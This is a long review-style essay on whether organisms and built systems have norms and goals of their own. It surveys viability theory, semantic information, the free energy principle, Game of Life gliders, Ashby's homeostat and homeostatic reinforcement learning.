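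Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals from whether the system is a candidate for having them. A full account of the heart would fill a book, so "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful shorthand and often sufficient, though they doubt that a heart is a candidate for having goals. The shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

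To find the candidates, they imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A bacterium usually could, and so could a whole hive of honeybees. A human gene couldn't, because it has to be in the right place among the cell's copying machinery. A skin graft couldn't either, because it dies without a blood supply.

Bourrat and Barron admit that the result depends on which environment we choose. But whether the thing survives there doesn't depend on us, so the test is only partly a matter of convention. A newborn kitten is a harder case for them, because it would soon die if we put it down at random away from its mother. Warmth is still good for the kitten, so the test seems to pick out things that can look after themselves rather than things that have norms.

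In Quanta Magazine, the philosopher Samir Okasha warns against confusing the claim that organisms are agents with the claim that they behave *as if* they were. If only the second is true, we need to explain why treating a bacterium as an agent works so much better than treating a rock as one. Any good answer will describe something about the bacterium, and a realist will say that this is its agency.

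### Neither fact nor fiction

De Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, rejects a choice that both sides seem to accept, between treating norms as facts we report and treating them as useful fictions. De Pinedo García thinks both options wrongly assume that language is always used to describe things.

The argument draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, so the two words don't mean the same. And people who disagree about whether something is good disagree about what to do, which needn't be true when they disagree about whether it's pleasant. Similarly, saying that a pond is a better environment for a frog evaluates the pond, while saying that it contains a certain protein only describes it, even if the protein is what makes it better.

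A frog that catches no flies dies even if nobody is watching, so the evaluation of its hunting is not a fiction. De Pinedo García says that we judge the hunting as good or bad because catching flies matters to the frog, not the other way around.

Part of the motive is ethical. If we had to discover normative facts before we could object to treating animals as mere things, we would have to stop objecting whenever we failed to find any. The philosopher Hartry Field made this point about torturing dogs, arguing that we shouldn't wait for a theory of moral facts before disapproving of it.

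This helps to explain why no list of chemical facts seems to add up to a norm. But de Pinedo García also denies that we should explain the frog's caring by facts about the frog, which makes it hard to see how we know that frogs care and toasters don't. We can't draw the line by ethical concern, because a warm lung is good for a tuberculosis bacterium and few of us feel concern for the bacterium. It seems better to say that facts about the frog make the evaluation appropriate, even if the evaluation does more than report them. Scientists could then study those facts, and someone trying to build a thing with norms would know what to aim for.

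### Fulda's two requirements

Realists want more than permission to talk about goals. Fulda (2025), in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency:

- **Causal location:** it must say what physical conditions produce agency, without using words such as "goal" to describe them.
- **Explanatory indispensability:** it must show that goals explain something that a description of the causes leaves out.

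The second depends on what it means to explain an action by its goal. When a cheetah turns left after a gazelle, nerves and muscles explain how it turned. We can infer from its goal of catching the gazelle that it would have turned right if the gazelle had. In general, if a system does X to reach G, then it would normally have done Y if reaching G had required Y. It would also have acted differently with a different goal. Because reaching the goal requires one response rather than another, we can judge whether the system's response was appropriate.

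Fulda thinks organisational accounts meet the first requirement but not the second. They locate agency in processes that maintain one another, but "the heart helps to maintain the body that maintains it" is just another causal explanation. He also objects that they treat failure as all or nothing, whereas an animal can fail to catch an insect and go on living. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, a cell in the precarious region is doing badly while still alive, which partly answers this objection. But the normative field is zero for a well-fed animal, so missing the insect wouldn't count as a failure by that measure.

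The ecological account, which Fulda and the philosopher Denis Walsh defend, starts from behaviour and uses three interdependent concepts. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep despite disturbances. A repertoire is what the system can do to reach its goal, and affordances are features of its situation that help or hinder it. Glucose affords nourishment to a bacterium, which reaches it by drawing on its repertoire of runs and tumbles. The account explains why the bacterium's swimming is appropriate, but not what physical conditions make something an agent.

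Fulda defends this by comparing agency with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, yet physicists can study how they flow without describing those molecules. Gold, in contrast, is defined by having 79 protons in each atom. Fulda thinks agency is like viscosity, so we should first identify agents by how they behave and then find out what produces that behaviour. The ecological account would do the first job and the organisational account the second.

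The comparison with viscosity fails on the question that matters most for norms, which is whether a goal is the system's own. Nobody needs to ask this about honey's viscosity. But a guided missile also corrects its course, and Fulda says that its goal is only derivative because its designers chose it. Nothing in the missile's flight shows whose goal it is, so we have to look at how the missile is organised or where it came from.

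Behaviour also leaves open what the goal is. Some mutant bacteria swim towards a chemical that they can no longer digest. Judging by their swimming alone, we might say that their goal is to reach the chemical and that they are succeeding. To say that they are making a mistake about food, we have to know what their metabolism needs. So an organism's constitution helps to determine its norm as well as producing its behaviour.

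### Two observers and one bacterium

If one microbiologist says that a bacterium's purpose is to stay alive and another says that it has no purpose, they will still agree that it dies if it gets too hot or goes without food for long enough. Unlike the standard for a working coffee machine, the amount of food the bacterium needs doesn't depend on what either of them wants, only on the bacterium and its surroundings.

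This shows that the bacterium's conditions of survival are facts about the bacterium and its surroundings, so observers don't simply make them up. Maturana and Varela didn't think they did. They accepted that a living system really does disintegrate when it loses its organisation, but denied that it has the purpose of avoiding disintegration.

The agreement doesn't show that dying is bad for the bacterium. The two people would also agree about the temperature at which a rock melts and how far a coffee machine can fall before it smashes. They would also have to agree on what they were observing. When a bacterium divides, one might say that the original has ceased to exist and the other that it now exists twice.

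They could get further by using Egbert's test, changing what the bacterium needs and watching whether it changes course. If it does, they will agree about that too, and the bacterium will differ from the rock, which does nothing to stay below its melting point. Survival would then be more than an outcome that an observer happened to pick, because the bacterium would adjust its own activity to what its survival requires.

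Even this wouldn't always favour survival. Some *E. coli* cells burst and release a toxin that kills rival strains but spares their close relatives. The observers can agree about how such a cell burst, what it released and which neighbours lived, but they will still disagree about whether it failed if one thinks a cell should preserve itself and the other thinks it should help its relatives multiply.

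## What must a formal theory of biological normativity provide?

A formal theory could state a standard for failure so exactly that two observers with different standards of their own would calculate the same answer from the same measurements of a bursting *E. coli* cell. It could also show how that answer depends on the cell. It probably couldn't make the two observers agree about whether the cell has failed.

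### The requirements

The models and objections so far suggest eight requirements:

- The theory should identify the individual without a designer's help. Whatever is good or bad is good or bad *for* something, and if researchers decide where that thing ends, they may get different norms from the same facts.
- It should derive the limits of survival from the system's own dynamics. If a programmer can delete the rule that kills a simulated cell and the cell then carries on, the limit never belonged to the cell.
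- It should grade states as better or worse, because two sick animals needn't be equally sick.
- It should allow error and recovery. A system that ceases to exist the moment it violates a norm is never doing badly.
- It should connect whatever fixes the norm with whatever produces the behaviour. Otherwise the system may do what is good for it only by luck, which is the dissociation problem.
- It should let one organism have several norms, and let them change. A smoker's habit and lungs have different needs, and a tadpole's needs change as it grows.
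- It should exclude candle flames and thermostats, or explain why they belong. A flame keeps itself going and a thermostat corrects errors, but few people think that either can do badly by a standard of its own.
- Scientists should be able to measure its quantities in a real organism, since otherwise the two observers would have nothing to settle their calculations with.

Some of these requirements are firmer than others. A theory of agents must connect norms with behaviour, but a theory of norms alone could leave that connection out. Warmth is good for a kitten even if the kitten does nothing to get warm. A theory that counted flames as having norms might also be right, as long as it explained what flames and bacteria have in common.

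Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, draws up a different list for a theory called Kerdotism, which treats value as gain and loss. On that list, a theory of norms should:

- start from the fact that living things have to keep up their organisation although disorder tends to increase;
- describe how an agent registers, compares and weighs different considerations;
- put those considerations on a common scale;
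- guide decisions by something more than a reduction in randomness;
- explain how evaluation unfolds over time, and how outcomes change later evaluations;
- extend to large-scale norms such as morality and possession.

The two lists partly overlap. Both tie norms to survival, and feedback from outcomes would help explain how norms change. But Kypreos restricts agency to living organisms at the outset instead of requiring the theory to find the individual, so the theory can't explain why a flame doesn't qualify. Kypreos is mainly interested in deliberation, and concedes that present methods can't directly describe the inner weighing that the theory postulates. Where the argument appeals to experience, it also assumes that agents are conscious of their gains and losses, which fits a person choosing between two jobs better than a bacterium.

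The common scale is worth borrowing, though, because a theory needs one even for simple organisms. To find the normative field, we have to say which of two helpful changes is smaller, and this is easy when only food matters. But suppose either two more units of food or one degree of cooling would save a cell. We can't say which change is smaller until we decide how much food is equivalent to one degree. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the field may be hard to identify when several environmental variables affect survival, and they don't offer a general method.

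### States from which survival is possible

Aubin's viability theory approaches norms through what a system could do. It starts with a set of permitted states, a rule dx/dt = f(x, u) for how the state x changes, and one or more controls u that can vary within limits. The viability kernel is the set of permitted states from which at least one choice of u over time keeps x within the permitted set forever.

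Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell makes a convenient example. Suppose that F, its concentration of food, can jump at once to any value between 0 and 2, and that the cell dies if A, the concentration of everything in its reaction network, falls below 0.5. More food always makes A grow faster or shrink more slowly, so a cell in trouble has its best chance with F at 2. The model's equation then gives:

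- dA/dt = −A(0.075A² − A + 1)
- this is zero when A = (1 ± √0.7)/0.15, so at A ≈ 1.09 and A ≈ 12.24

If A is below about 1.09, the cell shrinks however much food it gets. At or above that value, some supply of food will keep it alive, so these states make up the kernel. (The earlier figure of 1.095 was a concentration of food, below which no cell can hold steady.) A cell with A = 1.0 is still alive, and with F at 2 it will stay alive for about 2.8 units of time, but no supply of food can prevent its death.

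The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary but does not affect this result. If the cell died at 0.3 or 0.9, the kernel would still begin at 1.09, because the chemistry has already determined by then whether the cell survives. The limit on food matters much more. If F could never rise above 1.4, the kernel would begin at about 1.76, and if F could never reach 1.095, there would be no kernel.

The kernel also accounts for organisms that survive only by constant adjustment. A cell that bursts when A reaches 3.5 has no viable region, but if its food supply can vary, almost every state between 1.09 and 3.5 belongs to its kernel. A cell with A = 2 could stay near that level indefinitely if something kept adjusting F around 1.3.

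A state is either in the kernel or outside it, so the kernel alone doesn't grade states. We can add a grade by asking how long a cell could go without any food and still be within reach of rescue. For the cell that doesn't burst, the equation gives these times:

| Starting A | Time without food before rescue becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 0.28 |
| 3 | about 0.80 |
| 10 | about 1.19 |

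This measure ranks cells that are in no danger, whereas the normative field is zero for all of them. Time can also serve as a common scale for needs that share no natural unit. People can survive for minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food, so we can say which shortage is most urgent. But this scale still measures only safety.

The kernel describes only what a system *could* do, so we need something else to describe error. McShaffrey and Beer calculate what a system *will* do. If a state is in the kernel but isn't asymptotically viable in their sense, a system in that state will die although it could have survived, and we can define this as a fatal mistake. For example, a cell might be able to reach food in time but swim the other way. What a system could do depends on which controls we allow. If we let F change instantly when the cell can only swim slowly, we will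 count some deaths as mistakes when the cell couldn't have avoided them.

McShaffrey and Beer's method finds the paths that just touch a limit without crossing it. Tracing those paths backwards in time gives the border between starting states that lead to survival and those that lead to death. They extend this to several organisms. When one dies, its variables drop out of the equations, and the others continue in whatever condition its death left them. Three cells can be alive or dead in eight combinations, and the method can show which cell dies first and whether the rest survive without it. This is useful for a theory of norms because a neighbour's survival may be one of the things an organism needs.

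With either method, however, someone must first say which variables make up the organism and at roughly what values it dies. We could also calculate a kernel for a heated room by deciding that it "survives" between 15 and 25 degrees. The mathematics would work just as well, so it can't be what distinguishes an organism from a room with a thermostat.

### Information that keeps a system alive

A bird that hides food for the winter has to remember where the food is. If we moved the bird to another forest, its memories would be as detailed as before but no longer match its surroundings, and it would probably starve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, based a measure on this idea. Ordinary information theory measures how strongly two things correlate, whether or not the correlation matters to either. Kolchinsky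 and Wolpert define *semantic* information as the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing.

To calculate the value of the information, they compare two versions of the same situation. In one, systems and environments keep their actual correlations, so each bird is in its own forest. In the other, they scramble the correlations, which amounts to assigning the birds to forests at random. They let both versions run for a chosen time, and the value of the information is how much worse the systems fare in the scrambled version.

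For the birds, this value is high over a year. If we swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble within a year as if we had left them in place, so the value for rocks is very low. A hurricane is more like an organism because it needs a constant supply of energy, but if we moved hurricanes to other stretches of warm sea, they would be in much the same state an hour later. A candle flame would presumably burn equally well in another still room with plenty of oxygen. The measure therefore seems to separate organisms from flames without an explicit rule to exclude flames.

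Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the calculation with a simulated agent in a row of five places. The agent starts in the middle, and the food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows where, which is worth log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat any food within one place of where it stands. If the food is in one of the middle three places, it doesn't matter which. Only three cases make a difference, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and telling them apart takes:

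- (2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5) + (0.6 × log₂ (5/3)) ≈ 1.37 bits

About 60 per cent of what the agent knows affects its survival. Scrambling everything it knows lowers its measured viability by about 22.1 bits, or 9.5 bits for each bit it knew.

The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detected food and then swam away from it would do better if it detected nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard allowing negative values as an advantage, because philosophers have long wanted a theory of meaning to allow for information that misleads.

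The weak point is the measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when a system is very likely to be in one of a few states and low when it could be in any of a great many. They reason that only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter are alive, so a system that could be in almost any state is almost certainly dead. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* cell's atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

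The converse doesn't hold, because a system can reliably be in one of a few states without being alive. A bacterium frozen solid would score well. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could become a different kind of thing and still score well. They admit that the scientist chooses the scale, but argue that continued existence is a less arbitrary choice than most, since an agent has to exist to achieve almost any other goal. They add that it may be possible to derive the scale from the dynamics.

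Thermostats are also harder to exclude than flames, because the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the device on the wall, scrambling its information about the room does it no harm. But if the system is the whole heated room, the same scrambling would let the temperature drift, and the room would seem to have meaningful information about the weather.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a way to avoid drawing the boundary between system and environment ourselves. We could try every possible boundary at every timescale and keep the ones that give the most semantic information. They propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, so this search would identify agents automatically. That would be a major advance, but they left it for future work, and it isn't clear that the search would exclude heated rooms.

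The measure also doesn't detect the dissociation problem. Scrambling the information that Barandiaran and Egbert's blind cell has about food would kill many such cells, so the measure would give the cell a high score. We would still need Egbert's test to find out that the cell is blind.

Later work differs on the role of survival. *The Physics of Life* (2025) keeps it central. It describes a simulation in which researchers made a forager's senses noisier to find out which correlations it needed to live. It also proposes experiments with flow reactors and synthetic cells, which would be the first steps towards measuring semantic information outside a computer. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) gives survival no special role, on the grounds that systems such as neural networks can carry meaning that isn't closely tied to their continued existence. This may well be right about meaning, but a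 theory of norms that also dropped survival would need some other basis for the difference between good and bad.

### Treating the probable as good

Karl Friston's free energy principle replaces limits of survival with probabilities. A living thing spends its life in a small range of states, so the states that suit it are also the ones we are likely to find it in. If p(s) is the probability that an organism senses s, then the surprise of s is −log p(s). A human body temperature of 37°C is unsurprising, and one of 30°C is very surprising.

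An organism can't usually calculate this surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. According to the principle, it behaves as if it were reducing another quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

- free energy = −log p(s) + D

D measures the gap between the organism's implicit guess about what is causing its sensations and the best guess it could make. The organism can reduce D by improving its guess, and it can reduce the surprise by acting, as a cold lizard does when it moves into the sun.

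The free energy account is attractive because, unlike the other candidates, it uses the same probabilities to define the preferred states and to drive behaviour, so within the theory any norm also guides action. Free energy also has a single unit, which makes hunger and cold comparable.

But if good states are defined as probable ones, error is hard to express. Suppose an animal is well fed on 90 days out of 100 and starving on the other 10. The surprise of being well fed is about 0.15 bits and that of starving is about 3.3 bits, which seems right. If a famine reverses the proportions, starving becomes the unsurprising state and being well fed becomes the departure from the norm. Canguilhem rejected statistical definitions of health for much the same reason.

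Defining a cell's preferred state as its most probable one still fails when the probabilities are measured over a longer time. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model with F fixed at 1.0, every cell eventually dies, so over a long enough time the most probable value of A is close to zero, and death would count as the state that the cell prefers.

Defenders of the principle reply that p belongs to a model that the organism's body embodies. It describes what is typical for an organism of that kind, not how often a particular organism has actually been in a state. A fish on a riverbank is in a highly improbable state for a fish, however long it lies there. So it can be in error and can recover by getting back into the water.

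This reply allows for error, but it must then explain what fixes the model. If natural selection fixes it, the norm comes from history, with all the difficulties of the selected-effects account. If the animal's own experience does, a long enough famine will change the norm. If a researcher writes the model, the norm is derived from the researcher. Kypreos similarly argues that what counts as good in such models depends, in practice, on the expectations the modeller encodes, so values are built in at the start instead of emerging.

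Even a model that really belongs to the organism might not match its needs. For example, a mutant bacterium might "expect" a chemical it can no longer digest. It would swim to the chemical, find what it expected, and starve, with no surprise until its metabolism began to fail.

The principle also offers a way to find individuals, by looking for Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. A cell's membrane is a plausible example, but the surface of a stone may qualify equally well. Which blankets we find also depends on the variables we choose to describe.

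Critics often object that the principle applies to almost anything that persists, including things that nobody considers alive. Many defenders accept this. Some of them reserve agency for systems that use their models to predict the likely consequences of actions and choose between them, which would exclude flames and simple thermostats. Others say that the principle is a piece of mathematics that was never meant to explain what makes life special, and that only particular models built with it can be tested experimentally. That defence is fair, but it means that the principle alone isn't a theory of norms.

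In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) examined whether the free energy principle could be combined with the view that organisms produce themselves and their own norms. They concluded that the two are in tension and hard to integrate. Growth may be one reason, since a tadpole that becomes a frog leaves its typical states even though nothing has gone wrong.

### Working out the limits of a glider

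All these candidates need someone to supply either the individual or its limits. Researchers have derived limits from an individual's own organisation in at least one case, though that individual is only a pattern on a grid.

The pattern occurs in the Game of Life, which John Conway invented. Each square of the grid is on or off, and all squares update together. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. One pattern that can arise is the glider, a group of five "on" squares that moves diagonally across the grid, reappearing one square further on after every four steps. There is no separate rule for gliders, and a glider exists only as long as its squares keep producing the right arrangement of new squares.

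Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to define precariousness precisely. They distinguish three kinds of fragility. Roughly, systemic fragility means that a whole system can fall apart into the material it arose from, processual fragility that a process can stop when the processes supporting it stop, and thermodynamic fragility that a physical system can run down for lack of energy. Which of these can happen depends on which parts the modeller has built in and which must maintain themselves. The squares of the grid never wear out because the program supplies them, but the glider emerges from the squares and can vanish.

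Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, then worked out exactly what a glider can survive. They did it in four steps:

1. They described the glider as a set of processes, each of which turns a square on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off.
2. They traced which processes create the conditions for which others. This gave a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 support no others, because they only make "waste" that the glider leaves behind, so they aren't part of the self-maintaining network.
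3. They worked out from the links how the processes must fit together in space, and recovered the 16 forms that a glider can take.
4. For each form, they found the surroundings in which a glider becomes another glider at the next step. All other surroundings destroy it.

The glider and the squares that can affect it over two steps make up a block of 78 squares. About 1.8 × 10¹⁴ arrangements of the block contain a glider that will survive the next step, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ contain one that won't. So if we filled in the surroundings at random, a glider would survive the next step about once in 786 times.

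Beer and colleagues derived the limit on what a glider can survive, rather than choosing it or writing it into the code. They believe that nobody had derived such a limit for an emergent individual before. But they had to decide what counts as destruction, and they count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even if a glider re-forms immediately afterwards. They acknowledge that someone who counted this as survival would get a different limit, so the result still depends partly on the observer. They also began with a pattern that people already recognised as a glider.

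Their result bears on how organisms could detect their own norms. Di Paolo's adaptive systems can detect when they are approaching the boundary of viability, but the glider's boundary depends partly on squares two steps away, which have no effect on it yet. A glider therefore can't detect its own boundary, even though that boundary comes from its own organisation. If the same is true of cells, they have to rely on proxies.

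The derivation also raises doubts about lists of essential variables. The squares that matter to the glider change from one step to the next, and some lie outside it. A fixed list, such as blood pressure and temperature, may be a convenient way to describe large animals rather than something every individual has.

However, the glider has very little of what a bearer of norms needs. It can't recover from damage, because any damage counts as its end. It can't do better or worse, and it has no way to regulate where it goes. The method explains where a limit can come from, but most of what makes a limit matter for behaviour is missing.

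Applying the method to a real cell is still a long way off. According to McShaffrey and colleagues, work so far has reached only patterns on grids. Researchers have begun to extend the derivation to a related family of automata with larger neighbourhoods, and the next targets are simulated chemicals that react and spread. Extending it to them will be difficult because a continuous system has no ready-made list of separate processes to connect.

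Biologists also don't know which processes a cell can't do without. McShaffrey and colleagues note that neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, can stay active for a while after expelling their DNA to trap microbes. They also explain that a cell that has started to destroy itself can recover, even with holes in the outer membranes of its mitochondria, the structures that supply most of its energy, if enough mitochondria survive to repopulate the cell. They suspect that no short list of processes will ever predict exactly when a cell dies. Biologists therefore measure signs of death in the laboratory rather than death itself.

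### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Mathematical versions of Dennett's intentional stance need much less information, because they start from a record of what a system does. We use them to test whether treating the system as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than treating it as having no goal.

Suppose that a bacterium makes ten moves and eight of them take it towards sugar. On one hypothesis it is after sugar but makes mistakes, so each move goes the right way with probability 0.8. On the other it wanders at random, so the probability is 0.5. The evidence favours the first hypothesis by this factor:

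- (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

The calculation allows for error because it counts the two wrong moves as failed attempts at the same goal. It also gives a degree of success, and an experimenter with a microscope can carry it out on a real organism.

But random wandering is a weak alternative explanation. The rule "the bacterium runs while sugar is increasing and tumbles while it is decreasing" would predict the same ten moves without mentioning a goal. To tell the two explanations apart, we need situations where their predictions differ. If we blocked the direct route, a system that was pursuing sugar should find a way round, even if this temporarily took it through places with less sugar. A bacterium that only responds to the gradient would do so only by chance. By this test, having a goal seems to depend on how wide a range of situations the goal predicts the system's behaviour in.

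A useful theory must also avoid finding goals everywhere. A rock always achieves the goal of lying where it is, and any sequence of moves achieves the goal of making exactly those moves. The theory must therefore penalise goals tailored to the behaviour, for instance by requiring that the description of the goal be much shorter than the list of moves it predicts. Other versions test whether we can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on sensibly. This lets us distinguish a system that acts badly from one that acts well on false information.

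A goal description can fit a system's behaviour without showing whose goal it is. For example, "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" is a short description of a thermostat that predicts well and still holds when someone opens a window. We also have to say which system's behaviour we are recording.

A record of a system's behaviour also doesn't show whether its goal is good for it. We need a separate account of the system's needs to judge that. For example, some mutant bacteria swim towards a chemical they can't digest, which we couldn't tell from their swimming alone.

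### Putting the candidates together

The candidates serve different purposes, so a theorist might try to combine them. She could derive an individual and its limits from a network of processes, as Beer and colleagues did. She could then calculate the kernel to find when survival is possible, and use the normative field or a margin of time to measure how urgent the individual's situation is. Scrambling would show which information the individual relies on, and changing its needs would show whether its behaviour changes with them.

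Nobody has done all this for one system, and the methods can't yet be combined. The derivation of limits works for separate squares on a grid, while the clearest results for the kernel and the normative field come from equations with one or two smoothly changing variables. Calculating a kernel also quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. A common approach divides each variable into small intervals and checks every combination. With 100 intervals each, two variables give 10,000 combinations and ten give 10²⁰, and a real metabolism involves hundreds of substances.

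The normative field is probably easiest to look for in living cells. A microbiologist could starve bacteria for different lengths of time, restore their food at different rates, and record which cultures recover. The slowest rate that saved a culture would be an estimate of its field, at least for that food.

However, such an experiment wouldn't show that the bacteria differ from flames. A small flame can lose heat faster than it produces it, and will go out unless someone shelters it or gives it more fuel. We could measure how quickly the fuel has to arrive to save it, and draw a field for the flame too. To exclude flames, the theory would have to add a condition about regulation, such as that the system must change its own behaviour when its needs change. That condition would also meet the requirement to connect norms with behaviour.

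The table shows how far each candidate currently meets the requirements. "Disputed" means the answer depends on which version of the free energy principle we accept.

| Requirement | Viability kernel | Normative field | Semantic information | Free energy principle | Glider derivation | Goal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the individual | No | No | Proposed, not yet done | Disputed | Partly | No |
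| Derives limits from the dynamics | Partly | Mostly | No | Disputed | Mostly | No |
| Grades better and worse | With a margin of time | Only in danger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows error and recovery | Partly | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Connects norms with behaviour | No | No | No | By assumption | No | No |
| Allows several changing norms | Several, but fixed | Possible in principle | No | Yes, through learning | Needs change at each step | Yes |
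| Excludes flames and thermostats | No | No | Flames, but not clearly thermostats | Disputed | No | Not thermostats |
| Measurable in a real organism | Only with few variables | Yes, for one food | Proposed, not yet done | Disputed | No | Yes |

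## Can a built agent have goals of its own?

People have tried to build things with goals since the 1940s, long before anyone had a formal theory of norms. Engineers have made robots with internal needs, chemists have made simple cells that partly maintain themselves, and software companies now sell language models as agents. One way to find out who sets the norm in each case is to imagine that the builder had chosen the opposite norm, and ask whether anything would then go wrong for the system itself or only for the people who wanted it to do something.

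### The homeostat

Ashby, who defined survival by essential variables, also built a machine around them, the homeostat, which he completed in March 1948. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes its four identical units, each with a needle on a hanging magnet. Currents in coils below the magnet pushed the needle one way or the other. These currents came from all four units, so each needle's position influenced every needle, including itself.

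The needles either settled or ran to the ends of their scales and stuck, depending on the strength and direction of these influences. Ashby set limits on their movement. When a needle passed its limits, the machine changed its connections at random, repeating this until a combination kept the needles in range. He called this ability ultrastability.

A simplified version with two needles shows how it works. Let x and y be the needles' distances from the middle, and a and b the strengths of the connections between them:

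- dx/dt = −x + a·y
- dy/dt = −y + b·x

If a × b is less than 1, both needles return to the middle after a push. With a = 2 and b = −1, for example, the product is −2. If somebody reverses the second connection, b becomes 1, the product becomes 2, and any slight push sends the needles to the ends of their scales. The machine then tries new values. If it picks each one at random between −2 and 2, about 80 per cent of the combinations work, so it usually recovers on the first attempt. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle found in a simulation that adding units lengthened the search.

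In 1949, Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's view that the machine was the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain. He said it took action on its own, unlike calculating machines, which only took orders.

Ashby's homeostat found combinations of connections that nobody had chosen. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) concludes from his work that ultrastable systems reorganise to preserve "internal norms", which would bring him close to the enactive theorists. But the limits on the homeostat's needles were internal only in the sense that Ashby had put them inside the machine. If he had wired it to change its connections whenever a needle was near the middle of its scale, it would have searched for ways to keep the needles at the ends, and this would not have harmed it. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, also asks how essential such variables can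 be if a system survives when they leave their limits.

Ashby had also imagined a homeostat on wheels that would look for bright places. Battle built one with two motors, four light sensors and a single lamp. Every three seconds the robot checked whether the light had fallen below a minimum and, if it had, changed its connections at random. Battle counted a combination of connections as stable if it lasted a minute.

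Many of the stable combinations made the robot spin on the spot, since staying put is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. Battle was more interested in goal-seeking, and picked a combination that made the robot circle the lamp in reverse, at about 6.7 seconds a lap. But spinning kept the light above the minimum just as well as circling did, so circling was the better result only because of Battle's interests.

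### Robots that see the world the wrong way round

People who wear goggles that swap left and right blunder about at first but gradually adapt. In 2000 Di Paolo looked for a similar recovery in simulated robots. He produced their controllers by artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly copies and varies the controllers that score best. To score well, a controller had to move the robot towards a light and keep the activity of its artificial neurons within limits. Whenever a neuron became too active or not active enough, its connections began to change.

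Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which had never happened during their evolution. The neurons' activity went outside its limits, so their connections changed, and eventually the robots approached the light again, even though nobody was scoring them for this any more.

This recovery is much more interesting than the homeostat's, because the limits on the neurons had nothing to do with light. The robots presumably recovered because evolution had made approaching the light the easiest way to keep their neurons within limits. But Di Paolo chose both of the criteria used to score the robots during evolution. If he had rewarded them for fleeing the light, the same mechanism would probably have restored fleeing instead.

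Di Paolo wanted more than this. In a later paper, *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), he asks what could make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful *for the robot*. His answer begins with autonomy, in the sense of a closed network of processes, and he considers whether habits, as well as metabolism, could form such a network.

### Rewards for keeping a body in balance

Most learning robots now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The reward is a number, and usually the designer decides what earns it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning calculates the reward from the agent's internal state instead. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives the rule:

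- reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

The drive measures how far the agent is from a set point, such as a certain level of energy, and β is a constant. Suppose the set point is 10 units of energy, a meal adds 3 units, and β is 1. The meal is good for a hungry agent with 4 units, because it reduces the drive from 6 to 3 and earns a reward of 3. The same meal is bad for a nearly full agent with 9 units, because it takes the agent to 12, which raises the drive from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −1.

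*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this framework explains how animals learn, and also some choices that look irrational. For example, suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An agent with 4 units of food, 6 below its set point, can have either a certain meal of 3 units or an even chance of 6 or nothing. The certain meal reduces its drive from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. The gamble offers an even chance of a reward of 36, which averages 18. The agent therefore chooses the certain meal, even though both options provide the same amount of food on average.

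*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes the agent's set points as fundamental to its viability and not arbitrary. That is true of an animal, whose body temperature can't vary much before its proteins stop working properly. In a simulation it is true only if the programmer makes other things depend on the set point. Otherwise the programmer could change the set point from 10 to 2, and the agent would learn to stay at 2 and come to no harm.

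The same work describes a way to make the variable matter, which it calls vulnerability. An agent in a bad state becomes worse at looking after itself. For example, a hungry agent might move more slowly and find less food. There may then be a level of energy from which it can't recover, and the programmer needn't have specified that level. But she did write the rule connecting energy with speed, and if she deletes it, the agent can keep going without food.

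A physical robot has limits that nobody can remove. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests that machines should monitor quantities such as their energy, heat and mechanical strain, and subtract a penalty from the reward when these leave their preferred ranges. It claims that these quantities then influence behaviour in ways that can't be reduced to objectives set from outside.

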